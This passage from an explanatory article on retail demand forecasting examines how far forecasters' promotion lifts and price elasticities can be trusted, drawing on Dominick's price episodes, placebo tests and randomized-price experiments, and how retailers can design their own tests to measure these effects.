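Whether an overstated lift does harm depends on how it is used. Suppose a merchant has to cancel half of the planned item-weeks and keeps those with the largest lifts stated by the world model. In the demand-following stores, this choice captured 99.4% to 99.7% of the lift available from the best possible half, compared with 45% for a random half. Multiplying every lift by 1.37 doesn't change their order, so the ranking can be accurate even when the lifts are heavily biased.

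Ordering stock is different because the quantity itself matters. Iyer added up the absolute differences between stated and true lifts, and the sum was 44% to 48% of the total true lift. If the true lifts sum to 1,000 units, orders based on the stated lifts would be wrong by 440 to 480 units, counting both surpluses and shortages.

I would be careful about blaming all of this on the merchants' planning.

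The figure was already 0.34 to 0.35 with random plans, and for LightGBM it was higher with random plans (0.56) than with plans that followed demand (0.50). Much of the error comes from individual weeks in which the model's estimate is too high or too low. The loss also falls on a merchant who orders promotional stock separately. The world models' whole forecasts for planned weeks were only 1.06 to 1.09 times actual sales, so a merchant who ordered to the whole forecast would avoid much of the bias, as long as they kept promoting in the same kinds of weeks.

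Picking the most accurate forecaster doesn't reliably help once merchants change their planning habits. In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, Iyer (2026) trained models on merchants' usual plans and scored them on plans nobody had run, such as deeper price cuts and promotions moved to quiet weeks. Across different kinds of model, better forecasters also did better on the new plans. Among versions of the same world model, the relationship could reverse, with a correlation of −0.69 in one setting where plans followed demand. But the correlation was close to zero (−0.05) in the same kind of store when plans followed demand even more strongly, so the reversal isn't a general rule.

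Some models improved greatly when the regular price was added as an input, which let them distinguish a lasting price change from a temporary cut. In stores whose price response matched the form of a simple log-linear regression, that regression's typical error on new plans fell from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.2. On real sales data, adding the recorded regular price did not clearly improve forecasts after lasting price changes, possibly because such changes are few and the records are imprecise.

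### Price episodes at Dominick's

Generated stores are simpler than real ones, so the audit also needed a real price effect for comparison. Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, ran pricing experiments in the early 1990s. *Finding Exogenous Variation in Data* (Abrams, Gui and Hortaçsu, 2017) describes how the experimenters assigned each store to usual, higher or lower prices in each category. A 10% price change moved sales volume by about 3%, an elasticity near −0.3. But the public sales files don't mark which stores and weeks were part of the experiments.

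Iyer therefore searched six product categories for episodes in which one store's regular prices differed from those of its zone, the group of stores meant to share the same prices. An episode had to last at least 12 weeks, with most of the store's items priced at least 3% above the zone's prices or most priced at least 3% below them. The search found 54 episodes, of which 38 had at least three comparable stores in the zone and 26 earlier weeks to compare with.

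The method for measuring their effect is difference in differences. Suppose a store raises its prices by 10% and its weekly sales go from 1,000 to 1,020 units. Taken alone, this looks as though higher prices increase sales. Over the same weeks, however, similar stores with unchanged prices go from 1,000 to 1,050. The comparison in logs is

$$\ln\frac{1020}{1000} - \ln\frac{1050}{1000} \approx -0.029$$

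and dividing by the log price change, ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, gives an elasticity of about −0.30. The first difference removes whatever is always different about the store, and the second removes whatever happened to all the stores that season. The method assumes that without the price change, the store's sales would have moved like its neighbours'.

For the comparison, Iyer trained each model on data up to the week before an episode and used it to estimate how the store's sales would have differed if its prices had stayed in line with its zone's. Each slope below is the change in log sales per unit change in log price, pooled across episodes.

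| Estimate | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, first eight weeks | −0.33 | −0.68 to 0.01 |
| Measured, whole episode | −0.52 | −0.81 to −0.23 |
| Measured at false dates, 26 weeks early | −0.26 | −0.72 to 0.19 |
| World model | −0.73 | −0.93 to −0.54 |
| LightGBM | −0.63 | −0.79 to −0.47 |

Both models' stated effects are about twice the response measured over the same eight weeks. The placebo test in the third row greatly weakens that comparison. Iyer pretended that each episode had begun half a year earlier, when prices had not yet moved, so the slope should have been near zero. It came out at −0.26, almost as steep as the real estimate. Since the method finds nearly the same effect without a price change, it can't show that the models are wrong.

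The single-episode results are even less reliable. In the placebo test, 42% of the episodes' 95% intervals excluded zero, when about 5% should have. Each interval is based on a few stores whose sales drift together for weeks, which makes the estimates look far more precise than they are.

The estimate of −0.33 may also be too small. Prices often began moving before the detected start, and in the eight weeks before it, 47% of store-weeks were already at least 3% off. Some of the supposedly normal comparison weeks therefore had the new prices, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The whole-episode slope of −0.52 is less affected by this and is closer to the models' stated effects.

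The price-direction check needs no measured effect, so it gave a clearer result on the same chain. In the tuned world models for the six categories, a deeper price cut lowered the forecast in 29% to 83% of steps. It did so nearly as often when Iyer counted only prices the item had already had in training. The models still forecast accurately. Over 703 configurations on all the audit's datasets, the number of checks passed had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

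### Random prices in 82 stores

A much larger experiment shows how misleading past prices can be. For *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest that set 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 test stores over 35 weeks, while 34 control stores priced as usual. The table gives the average elasticity the researchers estimated from each group's prices.

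| Stores | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control, usual prices throughout | −1.63 | −1.97 |
| Test, usual prices and then random ones | −2.05 | −0.34 |

Estimates from ordinary prices made shoppers look about six times as sensitive to price as the experiment did. The gap can't be explained by the test and control stores being in different markets, because the test stores had looked slightly more sensitive before the experiment began. Bray and colleagues controlled for promotions, allowed for slower responses, and used several standard instruments, including wholesale prices, but none of these closed the gap.

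The false estimates were also the more plausible ones, so economists who judged estimates by the field's expectations would have kept the wrong ones. Basic pricing theory implies that a profit-maximising shop faces an elasticity below −1, since otherwise it could earn more by raising its prices. All three estimates from ordinary prices fit this theory, but the experimental one did not. Bray and colleagues suspect that a researcher who found a valid instrument would have left the result unpublished.

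The −0.34 figure describes only one chain's response to price changes that lasted a few weeks, and shoppers may respond differently to a permanent change that they have time to notice. However, another experiment supports the same conclusion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Comparison with Experimental Results* describes a retailer that raised prices by 8% in a random third of its stores. Those stores sold no fewer units than the control stores, although the speaker's own model implied a category elasticity of about −0.5 to −0.8.

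### Designing a measurement

A retailer that runs its own test can avoid most of the problems with the Dominick's episodes.

To measure a promotion's lift, the merchant can plan promotions as usual and then cancel some of them at random. The promoted and cancelled weeks then have the same hidden demand on average, so comparing them removes the extra 0.10 in the worked example. None of Iyer's checks would have found that bias, and public retail data contain no measured promotion effect to compare with. The randomization also needs checking. Bray and colleagues, for example, confirmed that their random price changes were unrelated to each product's earlier revenue.

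Prices should change in full on one date, and somebody should record that date and which stores changed. Otherwise, the assignments can be hard to recover later, as they were at Dominick's. Abrams and colleagues tried to recover the experimental assignments there from the prices alone, and their results matched the surviving documents for a little over 70% of store-weeks. They found signs that some of the mismatches came from errors in the documents.

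**Use enough stores.** Suppose half the test stores raise prices and half lower them. Let s be the standard deviation of one store's estimated response, d the log price change and Δ the difference in slope that the test has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of stores should be about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta\,d}\right)^2$$

In Iyer's placebo test, s was 0.12. A retailer would need about 78 stores, twice the number of scored episodes, to distinguish a slope of −0.33 from −0.73 with 10% price changes, but only 22 stores with 20% changes. Larger price changes are therefore the quickest way to get a clear answer, although they put more revenue at risk and may produce a different response.

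The formula assumes that the stores' errors are independent. If every pair of n stores has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.6, even a thousand stores count for fewer than two. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, uses this to argue for a few deliberate, independent price changes over more years of ordinary records. For soft drinks at Dominick's, about five such changes would match the precision of about 700 ordinary units, though the median advantage in nine other categories was smaller, at 40 to one. These figures come from calculations on past data, and nobody has yet run the experiments. Cadahia Delgado also shows that a shock shared by all the treated stores, such as a competitor's response, sets a limit on precision that adding stores can't overcome. Repeating the test in another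 season helps, because the new season brings a different shock.

**The model should predict what the test measures.** It should train only on data from before the test, then predict the difference between the two arms for the same stores, weeks and prices. The retailer should decide beforehand how large a disagreement would matter. A predicted lift 1.4 times too high may be acceptable for choosing which weeks to promote, but probably not for ordering stock.

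The test should also cover the changes the retailer is considering. In his follow-up study, Iyer added random price cuts and promotions to 5% of the training weeks, keeping the cuts within the merchants' usual range of 10% to 40%. The plain world model's typical error on new plans fell only from a factor of 4.0 to 3.9, partly because the tests included no deeper cuts or lasting price changes. A retailer that has measured a lift should therefore use the measured figure for its orders rather than rely on retraining to correct the model.
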